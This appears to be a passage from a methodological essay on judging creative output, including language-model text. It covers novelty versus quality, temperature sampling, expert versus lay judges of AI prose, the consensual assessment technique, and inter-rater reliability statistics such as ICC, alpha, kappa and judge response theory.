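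Eric Rietzschel and colleagues reported in 2010 that people choosing among their own ideas favoured feasible and desirable ones over original ones. People may recognize that an idea is both new and useful and still prefer a safer one. They choose more creative ideas when a researcher tells them to aim for creativity, so part of the preference for safe ideas may come from how they understand the task.

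The University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas* (2020) describes two experiments in which some participants chose ideas by intuition and others deliberated. The intuitive group's choices were more original and no less useful. That group also picked more of the ideas that the researchers had classified in advance as both highly original and highly useful.

### Generators that damage what they make new

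With language models, the obvious way to get less predictable text is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The model first gives every candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$. The probability of choosing it at temperature $t$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}$$

Suppose the best candidate for the next word scores 2 points higher than another. The best candidate is about 55 times as likely to be chosen as the other at a temperature of 0.5, about 7.4 times as likely at 1, and about 2.7 times as likely at 2. A higher temperature therefore makes unusual words more likely, whether they are inspired or senseless.

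Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested how temperature affects stories in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024). They gave Llama 2-Chat, a 2023 model, the prompt "Write a story" at seven temperatures between 0.001 and 2. Thirty-six people each rated five of the 31 resulting stories on five-point scales, without knowing the temperatures. The raters judged novelty against a reference story that the model wrote by always choosing the most probable token.

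For each one-point increase in temperature, novelty rose by about 0.31 points and difficulty of understanding by about 0.24. Across the whole temperature range, novelty rose by roughly 0.6 points and clarity fell by roughly 0.5. Both effects are small, and the loss of clarity barely reached statistical significance. The study used one prompt and one model, and agreement on novelty was fairly low. The researchers also limited each choice to the 50 most probable tokens, because text quality would otherwise have deteriorated quickly at high temperatures.

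Because the researchers set the temperature themselves, the rise in incoherence is an effect of this method and doesn't show that a new story has to be harder to understand. Saakyan and colleagues found a link between unusual wording and loss of sense in model-written passages but not in human-written ones, which suggests that the tradeoff depends on who or what is writing.

More recent results on research ideas also vary. In two of the model families that Wang and colleagues tested, GLM and Nemotron, the 2026 releases gained local novelty (relative to the supplied papers) but lost quality. In Gemma, quality rose and local novelty fell. These changes look like a trade-off, but changing how the papers were selected did not produce one. Of five selection methods compared on the 2025 models, choosing highly cited papers gave the highest average quality (5.9 out of 10) and novelty (3.3 out of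 5), although the differences were modest.

### Research ideas before and after someone carries them out

All these quality scores for research ideas came from reading descriptions of them. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Reviewers gave the model's ideas an average novelty score of about 5.6 out of 10, against 4.8 for the experts' ideas, but rated them slightly lower on feasibility. These ratings alone suggest a modest trade-off between novelty and practicality.

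In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned 43 other researchers an idea from either an expert or the model. Each spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper on it. New reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier advantage disappeared, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures.

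Reviewers who score a proposal's usefulness have to predict whether the data will be available, whether a simpler method would do as well, and whether the proposed method will work. After the project, they can see much of this in the results. The change in scores suggests that their predictions were too optimistic, and more so for the model's ideas than for the experts'.

That error is the opposite of a bias against novelty, since reviewers overrated the ideas they had found newer by more than the others. But the study compared ideas by source, not by level of novelty, so reviewers may have overrated the model's proposals for another reason, such as sounding more workable. Novelty scores fell too, perhaps because reviewers saw similarities to earlier work in the full papers, or because disappointing results lowered their opinion of everything else. The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the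 size of the drop may not apply to current models.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 study uses newer models but evaluates only proposals. Its model judge's scores correlated with the average ratings of three PhD students at 0.31 for quality and 0.68 for local novelty. With only 20 ideas, a correlation of 0.31 could easily be due to chance. But people do not always find usefulness harder to judge than novelty. Two experienced raters in Falk and colleagues' study agreed more on the usefulness of 30 hackathon projects than on their novelty (kappa was 0.53 for usefulness and 0.18 for novelty when scores were sorted into low and high), though raters can agree on how useful a project sounds and both be wrong.

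### Designs that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one thing and hold the others steady:

| Explanation | Hold steady | Change | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges mark down the unfamiliar | The ideas | How familiar they seem to the judges | Usefulness scores rise with familiarity, mainly for new ideas |
| The method damages the output | The judges and the level of novelty | How the generator achieves novelty | Quality differs between methods |
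| New ideas really are worse | How people carry out the ideas and measure success | The novelty of the ideas they carry out | Newer ideas have worse results |

For the first test, half of the judges could read a short introduction to an unfamiliar approach before scoring a proposal that uses it. The judges should also score a conventional proposal, a comparison the running-shoe experiment lacked. Researchers studying typicality bias in preference data need the same kind of control, because they have to compare familiar and unusual answers of equal quality. For the second test, an evaluator could match stories on judged novelty, then compare those written at a high temperature with those written from a prompt that asks for an unusual premise.

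The third test is the most expensive, since someone has to carry out the ideas. It also needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on a reader's impression, such as whether a treatment works or a program runs faster. And the researchers have to choose ideas at random across the whole range of novelty, because picking the most promising ones can create an apparent trade-off between novelty and usefulness. Suppose each proposal is high or low on novelty and high or low on usefulness, and all four combinations are equally common. The correlation is zero, but if a funder rejects the proposals that are low on both, the correlation among the rest is -0.5.

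If new ideas are worse on average, they may still be the better choice for someone who can try several, as with Model B's jokes. Suppose every familiar idea is worth 6, while each new one is equally likely to be worth 2 or 9. The new ideas average 5.5, but the best of three averages about 8.1. This advantage comes from the wider spread in value, which judges may not notice from descriptions. In Boudreau and colleagues' study, scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for the others.

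## Choosing the judges: experts, near-experts or the public

The choice of judges can reverse a result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and general readers to compare pairs of short literary passages, one by a person and one by a language model. When the models had worked from a prompt alone, the writers usually thought the human passage was better written, while the readers leaned towards the model's.

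### What each kind of judge knows

Creativity researchers sort judges by how well they know the field. Experts, such as poets with published books, have standing in it. Near-experts, whom researchers usually call quasi-experts, have some training or long experience but no such standing. Novices have none of these, though they may be the people a product is for.

In *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) would use the Academy Awards, where film professionals vote, to predict which films will influence later film-making, and the People's Choice Awards, where the public votes, to predict which will make the most money. The two groups can disagree about a film without either being wrong, because they are answering different questions.

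The same goes for coffee jokes. Ordinary readers are the authority on whether a joke makes them laugh, though a comedian can predict their reaction. The comedian is more likely than they are to know that the mugging joke is old.

Novices are most likely to go wrong when judging novelty, because they compare a work with the little they have seen. *Consensual Assessment in the New Domain of E-Textiles* (Phonethibsavads, Dahn and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study of improvised theatre in which novices gave much higher scores to scenes built on gimmicks, such as asking the audience to fill in lines. Experts preferred scenes with strong basic technique, perhaps because they had seen the gimmicks in their first classes. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* raises a similar concern that non-expert judges may favor text a language model has memorized.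 However, in a 1996 study of student art, experts and interested non-experts gave correlated scores for originality but not for craftsmanship or quality.

### Poets, fiction writers and students

Much of the evidence comes from the consensual assessment technique (CAT), which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. People who know a field independently rate how creative each work in a set is relative to the others. They use their own sense of what is creative, without a definition or checklist. The technique's claim to validity depends on the judges' expertise, so it matters whether cheaper, less expert judges would give the same ratings.

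In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) had 205 college students each spend about ten minutes writing a science-fiction poem modelled on haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) did the same with short stories written in ten minutes, with ten published writers as the experts.

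The single-judge figures in this table come from applying a standard formula to the published panel figures.

| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one expert | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Reliability of one student | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Reliability of ten experts | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Reliability of ten students | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Reliability of all the students | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Correlation between expert and student averages | 0.22 | 0.71 |

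The students' reliability of 0.94 in the fifth row mostly reflects their number, since averaging over 100 ratings removes most of the noise. It doesn't show that they were better judges than the poets. The students shared a standard, but the correlation of 0.22 means that it was not the poets' standard. Noise doesn't explain the mismatch, because correcting for it raises the correlation only to about 0.24 for poems and about 0.77 for stories. Recruiting another thousand students would have measured the students' opinion of the poems more precisely, but it wouldn't have brought that opinion closer to the poets'.

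The students also seemed to rate the poems more generously, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09. That comparison is doubtful because the paper lists the students' highest average for a poem as 6.88, on a scale that ended at 6. If the students used a longer scale, their averages would be too high, but this wouldn't affect the correlation.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that students matched the experts better on stories than on poems because more of them read fiction than poetry. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the students agreed with one another no better on stories than on poems. The expert panels also differed: all the fiction judges had experience reading student work, while the poets generally read much better poems than these. A poet used to publishable work may see little difference between two haiku written in ten minutes, which would lower the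 poets' agreement with one another and with the students.

Even the 0.71 correlation with the fiction experts took about 100 students. With ten, the expected correlation would be about 0.54. Kaufman and Baer think that 0.71 might be good enough for comparing groups of stories, such as those from two teaching methods, but not for high-stakes judgments of individuals. By the same logic, a large public panel might do for comparing two models' average stories but not for picking the best story. The comparison only works if the panel's differences from expert opinion affect both models equally.

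### How close near-experts come

In Kaufman and Baer's review, near-experts agree with experts considerably more than novices do. Creative writers, schoolteachers and psychologists who study creativity all rated 27 stories and 28 poems. The psychologists' ratings correlated with the writers' at 0.67 for stories and 0.87 for poems, and the teachers' at 0.69 and 0.73. The ratings of gifted high-school students with a strong interest in writing correlated with the combined experts' at 0.77 for stories and 0.78 for poems. For films, college students' ratings correlated with professional critics' at 0.43, while film fans' ratings on review websites correlated at 0.72.

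People with related knowledge do not always rate work as experts do. When Amabile asked artists and psychologists to rate collages by 22 girls, the correlation between the two groups was only 0.44. Kaufman and Baer therefore want researchers to show that their near-experts match experts on the kind of work being judged. An evaluator with thousands of model outputs could do this by having experts and near-experts rate the same small sample first.

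The e-textiles study tested near-experts as judges in a field with few experts. E-textiles are clothes and accessories with working electronics sewn in, such as a cycling jacket with turn signals. Three pioneers of the field, four schoolteachers with about 100 hours of experience teaching it and 19 student teachers with no such experience rated 40 projects from 1 to 5. Reliability was 0.83 for the pioneers, 0.77 for the schoolteachers and 0.68 for a typical group of four student teachers.

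Phonethibsavads and colleagues also calculated the reliability of every panel that combined two pioneers with two schoolteachers. The average was 0.79, and only three of the 18 panels fell below 0.7. If the schoolteachers had applied a very different standard, mixing the groups should have lowered agreement more than that.

But the schoolteachers gave an average score of 3.27, the same as the novices, while the pioneers gave 2.58. The schoolteachers may have ranked the projects in roughly the same order as the pioneers but scored them all more generously. With so few judges, the difference could be due to chance. (The article calls the gap between novices and experts significant, but its table gives a *p*-value of 0.075, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.) Near-experts therefore look like a reasonable choice for ranking outputs, but a riskier one for deciding whether any of them meets a professional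 standard.

Training may also narrow the gap. Stephen Dollinger and Marina Shafran showed five people with a psychology background some drawings with experts' ratings. The five then rated 20 new drawings, and their scores correlated at 0.87 and 0.90 with those of five artists. The study was tiny, and Kaufman and Baer doubt that such training would carry over from, say, poems to stories.

### Objections to expert consensus

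Experts may agree because they were all taught the same things. Kaufman and Baer raise this problem, asking how experts can judge work that might change the rules that gave them their standing. They reply that such work is very rare in creativity research, and that experts are usually still the best judges of it. That is a good answer for ten-minute poems, but it is less reassuring if we hope a model will propose an idea its field has overlooked, especially because Boudreau and colleagues found that expert evaluators gave the most novel medical proposals lower scores.

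Agreement can also depend on the state of the field. Phonethibsavads and colleagues suspect that the e-textile pioneers agreed because they were still working out common standards for a young field, and that later artists may diverge as they try to stand out. Eminent judges may also disagree. When Maud Hickey asked three composers to rate children's music, their ratings were too inconsistent to use, while music teachers agreed well. Cseh and Jeffries (2019) conclude in *A Scattered CAT* that expertise "only sometimes increases consensus" (quoted by Phonethibsavads and colleagues).

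A second objection is that "expert" has no firm definition. Kaufman and Baer use a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) candidate as their example of a near-expert, yet nearly all of Chakrabarty and colleagues' expert judges are MFA candidates. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees only the word "expert" might picture quite different people. Haiying Long's team reviewed 84 studies that used the technique and found that their methods varied widely, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid*. An evaluator should therefore report what the judges have done and for how long.

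Technical skill can also influence creativity ratings. Amabile found correlations as high as 0.77 between the two. Skilled people may be more creative, but judges may also mistake polish for creativity. Jeffries (2015), in *A CAT with caveats*, tested whether instructions could help judges separate them. Sixteen professional designers rated work by thirty design students, who had each made one piece that expressed a word through its lettering and another that paired two images. For each task, half the designers received an extra instruction to rate creativity alone, even though it might overlap with technical execution or aesthetic appeal.

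With the extra instruction, reliability was 0.82 instead of 0.73 for the lettering and 0.80 instead of 0.75 for the images. The correlation between a student's scores on the two tasks was 0.43 with it and 0.11 without it. These results are what one would expect if technique had been interfering with the ratings. The evidence is indirect, though, because the designers never rated technique itself. Jeffries also calls the differences in reliability slight. The instruction is only one sentence long, so evaluators of language models may as well include it. Models easily produce clean, grammatical prose, and a judge who rewards polish will tend to overrate their creativity.

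### Trained writers and general readers on AI prose

Chakrabarty and colleagues summarized earlier work as showing that prompting alone had not produced literary fiction as good as that of professionally trained writers. Their own experiment confirmed this with expert judges but not with the public. They then changed how the models learned to write.

Researchers recruited 28 writers from leading US MFA programs. Each writer received a description of a scene, 20 sample passages by a famous author and notes on that author's style, then wrote up to 450 words in that style. Three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same prompts. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing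 which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

| How often judges chose the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned models, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned models, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The first two rows convert the published odds ratios into percentages. When trained writers judged the quality of prompted models, the odds ratio was 0.13, which means the AI passage won a little over one comparison in four. The ratio divides the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds. Reading it as the AI passage's odds alone would wrongly give about one in nine.

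The experts and the public disagreed about whether human or prompted AI text was better, so replacing the experts with a large public panel would have reversed the conclusion. One reason is that the experts, who were trained writers, disliked text with the marks of AI, while general readers minded them much less. The more confident an AI-detection program was that a prompted passage came from a model, the less often the experts chose it. Clichés explained about 16% of this relationship. After the models were fine-tuned, the program flagged 3% of the AI passages, down from 97%, and the experts' preference reversed.

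General readers also agreed very little with one another. On writing quality, their kappa was 0.08 for prompted models and 0.12 for fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for the trained writers. This may reflect varied tastes more than carelessness, but it means a handful of general readers could easily pick a different winner.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examines the reasons judges gave. It uses the same experts and design, so it isn't an independent replication, but it reports on a separate group of 131 lay judges. The lay judges tended to praise passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author known for very long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations and paid more attention to the narrator's perspective, the imagery and how particular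 phrases worked. Before fine-tuning, the AI passage won a majority of lay votes in only 56% of 150 pairs, which the paper describes as no clear preference, although its abstract says that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing.

Experts don't always apply their own standards. One writer, after learning that they had preferred some AI passages, admitted to looking "primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

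These results cover short imitations, and the human competitors were early-career writers, not the famous authors themselves. A longer text may give readers more time to notice faults. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) had avid readers compare human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts, and they preferred the human ones. Translation differs from original writing, but this result is a good reason not to assume that a preference at 450 words would hold for a whole book. The imitation experiment also couldn't detect repetition across passages, because each fine-tuned model wrote only one.

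### Telling judges that a text is AI-written

The judges in those comparisons did not know who had written each text. To find out how an authorship label affects judgments, researchers have to change the label while keeping the text the same.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, tested how author labels affect ratings of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each participant read one story with a line naming a human author, a line naming Claude, or no author line. Among the 254 people in the final analysis, the average rating out of 7 was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. These differences could easily be due to chance.

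The experiment was too small to rule out a modest penalty for the AI label. The 95% confidence interval for the human label's advantage, calculated from the published averages, runs from about -0.2 to 0.6 points. The researchers also excluded 43 people who misremembered the label. These people were unusually common in one of the human-labelled groups, so excluding them slightly weakens the benefit of random assignment.

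Labels had a much larger effect on beliefs about effort. Participants typically guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when it had a human label and 6 minutes when it had an AI label. People who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more, although their enjoyment may have raised their guesses. People with negative attitudes to AI were less willing to recommend a story with the AI label, so a panel's mix of attitudes could affect its scores.

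*The human-authorship halo (2025)* did find a penalty. Its experiments used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one incident in many styles. Human evaluators favored text labeled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points, and language models favored it by 34.3. The effect among human evaluators is small by the usual conventions, and Todasco and Cesare's experiment could have missed an effect that small, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

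An evaluator comparing texts should therefore hide who or what wrote them. To learn how the public will respond to work with an AI label, the evaluator should show the label to one group of judges and have a second group rate the same text without it.

### Panels for jokes, literary fiction and research proposals

None of the panel comparisons above used jokes or research proposals, so the first and last of these choices are extrapolations.

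When jokes are written for a general audience, members of that audience should judge how funny they are. Kaufman and Baer suggest that practical jokes and social-media posts need very little expertise to judge, and written jokes are probably similar. The panel has to be large, however. If readers agree about jokes as little as the students did about stories, it would take about 36 of them to reach a reliability of 0.8, compared with four of the fiction experts. To judge novelty, the evaluator should use a few comedy writers or devoted fans, or check the jokes against a list of known ones.

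A sensible panel for judging the literary merit of fiction is five to ten published writers or editors who regularly read that kind of fiction. MFA students could replace some of them after their judgments are checked against the experts' on a shared sample. A publisher who cares about sales also needs a panel of ordinary readers, and should report its verdict separately. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' first condition, averaging the quality preferences of experts and ordinary readers would give 42% for the AI passages, which describes neither group. Both panels should read passages long enough for repetition and loose plotting to show.

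Specialists should judge whether a research proposal's method could work, because the public cannot tell. Patients or other users may be better judges of whether the problem matters to them. PhD students are a natural choice of near-expert, but the three who rated ideas for Wang and colleagues barely agreed on novelty relative to the whole literature, so judging that kind of novelty also requires a literature search. A few researchers from neighbouring fields are worth including too, because the specialists closest to a topic judged more harshly in Boudreau and colleagues' study, and nobody knows whether they were right.

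## Collecting ratings and reading agreement among judges

After choosing a panel, such as ten comedy fans to rate a few hundred coffee jokes, an evaluator has to decide what to tell the judges, how they will record their opinions and what to conclude when they disagree. Creativity researchers usually start from the consensual assessment technique (CAT).

### The consensual assessment procedure

Cseh and Jeffries list the guidelines that Teresa Amabile and her colleagues set for the technique. In order, a researcher should:

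1. Collect works that people made for the same task or a similar one.
2. Recruit judges with experience in the field.
3. Ask them to rate creativity independently, with no definition, training or discussion.
4. Show the works to each judge in a different random order.
5. Tell judges to rate each work relative to the others in the set, not against the masterpieces of the field.
6. If the task is new to research, have judges rate other qualities too, most often technical execution and aesthetic appeal.
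7. Check how well the judges agree before averaging their ratings.

Agreement among judges is informative when they rate independently, since otherwise one confident judge could persuade the others. Random order stops fatigue, or the contrast with a brilliant previous joke, from always lowering the ratings of the same items. Rating technical skill as well as creativity shows whether judges treat the two as separate.

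Judges are not given a definition of creativity. Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004), in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, reprint the instructions from an earlier study. The instructions tell judges that creativity may overlap with imagery, organization and even grammar, then ask them to "use that mysterious expert sense to rate the stories for creativity". Judges do not have to explain or defend their ratings.

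Baer and colleagues had 13 writers, teachers and psychologists rate 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by American eighth-graders. They encouraged the judges to sort each group into low, medium and high piles, then split the piles to make six levels. The pupils had written for many assignments, which could have made comparison hard, but the reliability of the panel's average rating was 0.94 for stories, 0.96 for narratives and 0.87 for poems.

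An evaluator who wants separate scores for quality and novelty has to define both for the judges, rather than let them use their own definitions. The rest of the procedure still applies.

### What changes for model outputs

Most CAT studies involve a few dozen or a few hundred works, but language models produce far more. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 prompts from each of 25 models, 125,000 in all. Cseh and Jeffries found no study of how many works a judge can usefully compare, though Amabile's early results hint that long rating sessions reduce agreement. In one data set they describe, each judge seems to have made 3,564 ratings, which would take about 30 hours at 30 seconds each.

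The evaluator has to draw a random sample and usually has to divide it among judges. If judges rate each joke relative to the others in their batch, ratings are hard to compare across batches, because a joke rated 6 among weak jokes may get only a 4 among strong ones. Including the same few jokes in every batch lets the evaluator see how much standards differ between batches.

Near-duplicates are a bigger departure from the original technique. If Model A's mugging joke appears ten times, a judge may find it funny at first and tiresome by the fifth time. The falling scores would then reflect the set's repetitiveness rather than how funny the joke is. It is better to group the near-duplicates, have judges rate one from each group, and count that rating once for every copy when averaging over the model's output. The evaluator can measure repetition separately.

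Amabile's collages and Kaufman's haiku-like poems were all roughly the same size, but one model may answer a story prompt in 100 words and another in 900. Judges differ over how much they want to read, so it is best to set a length in the prompt. If lengths still vary widely, the evaluator can compare answers of similar length or include length in the analysis.

### Rating scales and pairwise choices

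CAT studies have used scales of three to ten points. Cseh and Jeffries cite research that favours five to seven, because reliability falls with fewer or more. On any scale, judges have to work out what each score means and keep to it for the whole session.

In pairwise choice, judges pick the better of two jokes, so a harsh judge and a generous one can give the same answer. With enough comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into a score for each joke. But the scores are only relative, so the top-scoring joke could still be bad.

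Comparing pairs also takes more time. A hundred jokes form 4,950 pairs, or about 34 hours of work at 25 seconds a pair. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 annotators judged paintings both ways and spent about 7 hours in total on ratings and 108 on pairs. They did the ratings first, so that knowing which paintings had won would not influence the scores. An evaluator can save time by sampling pairs. If each joke appears in ten pairs, the 500 comparisons take about three and a half hours.

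Published comparisons of the two methods are easy to misread. Annotators for *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) judged how well replies suited people with concerns about vaccines. They agreed on 57.3% of direct choices between two replies but only 44.2% of scores from 1 to 5, which makes pairwise choice look more reliable. However, two people guessing at random would agree on half of the two-way choices and only a fifth of the five-point scores. Measured against guessing, the scores did better. (The researchers also collected the scores in an earlier round that paid less, so neither comparison is clean.)

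For quality, a rating scale is a better default than pairwise comparison because the evaluator usually needs to know whether an answer is good enough. Pairwise comparisons are more useful when two models are close in quality. They should include an "about the same" option so that judges don't have to invent a preference between near-duplicates.

### Consistency and absolute agreement

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the items. Researchers use two main kinds. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ be the variance due to real differences between jokes, $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ the variance due to some judges being harsher than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ everything else. For a single judge,

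$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Suppose Ana gives three jokes 3, 5 and 7, and Ben gives the same jokes 1, 3 and 5. Ben is always two points lower, so there is no residual error. The item variance is 4 and the judge variance is 2. The consistency ICC is 4/(4 + 0), or 1, while the absolute-agreement ICC is 4/(4 + 2 + 0), or about 0.67.

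Consistency is enough for ranking jokes that both judges have rated, since Ben's harshness lowers every score equally. Absolute agreement matters when there is a pass mark. If jokes need a 5 to go into a book, Ana would accept two and Ben one. It also matters when different judges rate different models, because the model Ben rates will look worse.

Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic in CAT studies, measures the consistency of a whole panel's total or average score. For $k$ judges,

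$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j s_j^2}{s_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

where $s_j^2$ is the variance of judge $j$'s ratings and $s_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of the items' total scores. Ana's and Ben's ratings each have a variance of 4, and the totals (4, 8 and 12) have a variance of 16, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 8/16), or 1. Alpha ignores harshness completely.

Krippendorff's alpha is a different statistic, which measures agreement between individual judges, corrected for chance. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.40 for seven joke writers who rated how funny 80 texts were. If that is Krippendorff's alpha, which is common in annotation studies, the average of all seven writers' ratings could still be quite reliable. If it is Cronbach's alpha, 0.40 describes the reliability of that average, and the panel's scores are mostly noise. A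 report should name the statistic and its version, and say whether it describes one judge or the average.

All these statistics depend on the items as well as the judges. With an item variance of 4 and an error variance of 4, the consistency ICC is 0.5. If the same judges, with the same error, rate a set of very similar jokes with an item variance of 1, the ICC drops to 0.2. Baer and colleagues credit their high reliabilities partly to the unusually wide range of ability in a national sample. A model that repeats itself will lower agreement even if the judges' error stays the same, and adding a few pages of gibberish to the set would raise it.

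### How many judges a score needs

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability $R$ of an average of $k$ judges from the reliability $r$ of one:

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With a single-judge reliability of 0.30, three judges give 0.90/1.60, or 0.56, and ten give 3.00/3.70, or 0.81.

| Judges | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
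| 20 | 0.90 |

Going from one judge to three raises the reliability of the average rating by 0.26, but going from ten to twenty raises it by only 0.09. Researchers in this field often treat 0.70 as the minimum reliability, which here takes six judges. For comparison, *Articulation Upper Bounds* reports that reviewers' ratings of manuscripts in scientific peer review have an average ICC of 0.34 across 48 studies. The average rating of three such reviewers would have a reliability of about 0.61.

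Cseh and Jeffries worry that recruiting more than about ten judges inflates consensus. Adding judges makes the average rating more stable, but the ratings of any two judges still correlate at about 0.30, so a report should give both the reliability of the average and the correlation between individual judges.

The formula assumes that new judges resemble the old ones and that their errors are independent. Running it backwards is also a useful check on published figures. Baer and colleagues reported a reliability of 0.87 for poems with 13 judges, which implies an average correlation of about 0.34 between two judges. Yet the three random pairs they tested had an average correlation of 0.66, which would give 13 judges a reliability of about 0.96. Stories and narratives show smaller mismatches in the same direction. The three pairs may have agreed more than most, and averaging over all 78 possible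 pairs would have shown whether they did.

### Why rare labels distort kappa

Kappa is for categories, such as "novel" and "not novel". It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that we would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Versions of kappa differ in how they calculate $p_e$, the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa bases it on how often each judge actually used each label. Free-marginal kappa assumes that random judges would use all the labels equally often, so $p_e$ is 0.5 for two labels. The two kappas can differ widely when one label is rare.

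Say two judges each mark 70 of 1,000 phrases as novel, and 20 of those phrases are the same:

| | Judge 2: novel | Judge 2: not novel |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1: novel** | 20 | 50 |
| **Judge 1: not novel** | 50 | 880 |

The two judges agree on 900 of 1,000 phrases, so raw agreement is 0.90. Each judge gives one label to 7% of the phrases and the other to 93%, so chance agreement for Cohen's kappa is 0.07² + 0.93², or about 0.87, and kappa is 0.03/0.13, or about 0.23. Free-marginal kappa sets chance agreement at 0.50, which gives (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.80. A reader would call the first kappa weak and the second strong, though both come from the same ratings.

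Both figures are calculated correctly, but the free-marginal one is high mostly because of the 880 phrases that neither judge found novel. It would still be 0.72 if the judges had never marked the same phrase as novel. Cohen's kappa, by contrast, can be low when labels are rare, because a few disagreements reduce it sharply even if the judges agree about nearly everything. The most informative number here may be the simplest, which is how often one judge calls a phrase novel when the other does. This happens 20 times out of 70, or 29% of the time, compared with 7% if the judges marked phrases at random.

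Saakyan and colleagues reported a free-marginal kappa of 0.78 for novelty among their professional writers. They chose this version because only 7% of the ratings were "novel" and, they explained, traditional measures suffer when a label is that rare. A free-marginal kappa of 0.78 means raw agreement of 89%. But writers who each labeled a random 7% of the items "novel" would have agreed about 87% of the time, so Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.15.

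The study's other totals also suggest that the writers rarely agreed on which expressions were novel, though they agreed that most were ordinary. About 600 of the 8,618 ratings (7%) were "novel", and these fell on 589 different expressions, so very few expressions can have struck two writers as novel. This doesn't undermine the study's main result, because its regression used individual ratings and allowed each writer a different threshold. But one "novel" vote is weak evidence that other writers would find an expression novel.

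Ordinary kappa also treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. For ordered scales, weighted kappa counts close ratings as partial agreement.

### Judge response theory

The statistics so far treat differences between judges as error, or ignore them. Nils Myszkowski and Martin Storme proposed in 2019 that researchers should model the differences instead. Their approach, judge response theory, borrows from the theory of school tests, which estimates a pupil's ability while allowing for the difficulty of each question. Here the joke takes the pupil's place and each judge takes the place of a question. In one common version, the probability that judge $j$ gives joke $i$ a score of at least $c$ is

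$$P(X_{ij} \ge c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_{jc})}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the joke's underlying level, with 0 as average. The severity $b_{jc}$ is the level at which the judge is equally likely to give at least $c$ or less than $c$. The discrimination $a_j$ describes how sharply the judge's scores respond to the joke's level.

The table shows the chance that each of three invented judges gives at least a 5 to a good joke ($\theta = 1$) and to a weak one ($\theta = -1$).

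| Judge | $a$ | $b$ | Good joke | Weak joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 18% |
| Severe | 1.5 | 2 | 18% | 1% |
| Undiscriminating | 0.3 | 0 | 57% | 43% |

A 5 from the severe judge is strong evidence that a joke is good, because that judge is about 17 times as likely to give a 5 to the good joke as to the weak one. The ratio is 4.5 for the typical judge and only 1.3 for the undiscriminating judge. The model therefore gives the three 5s different weights instead of counting them equally, as an ordinary average does.

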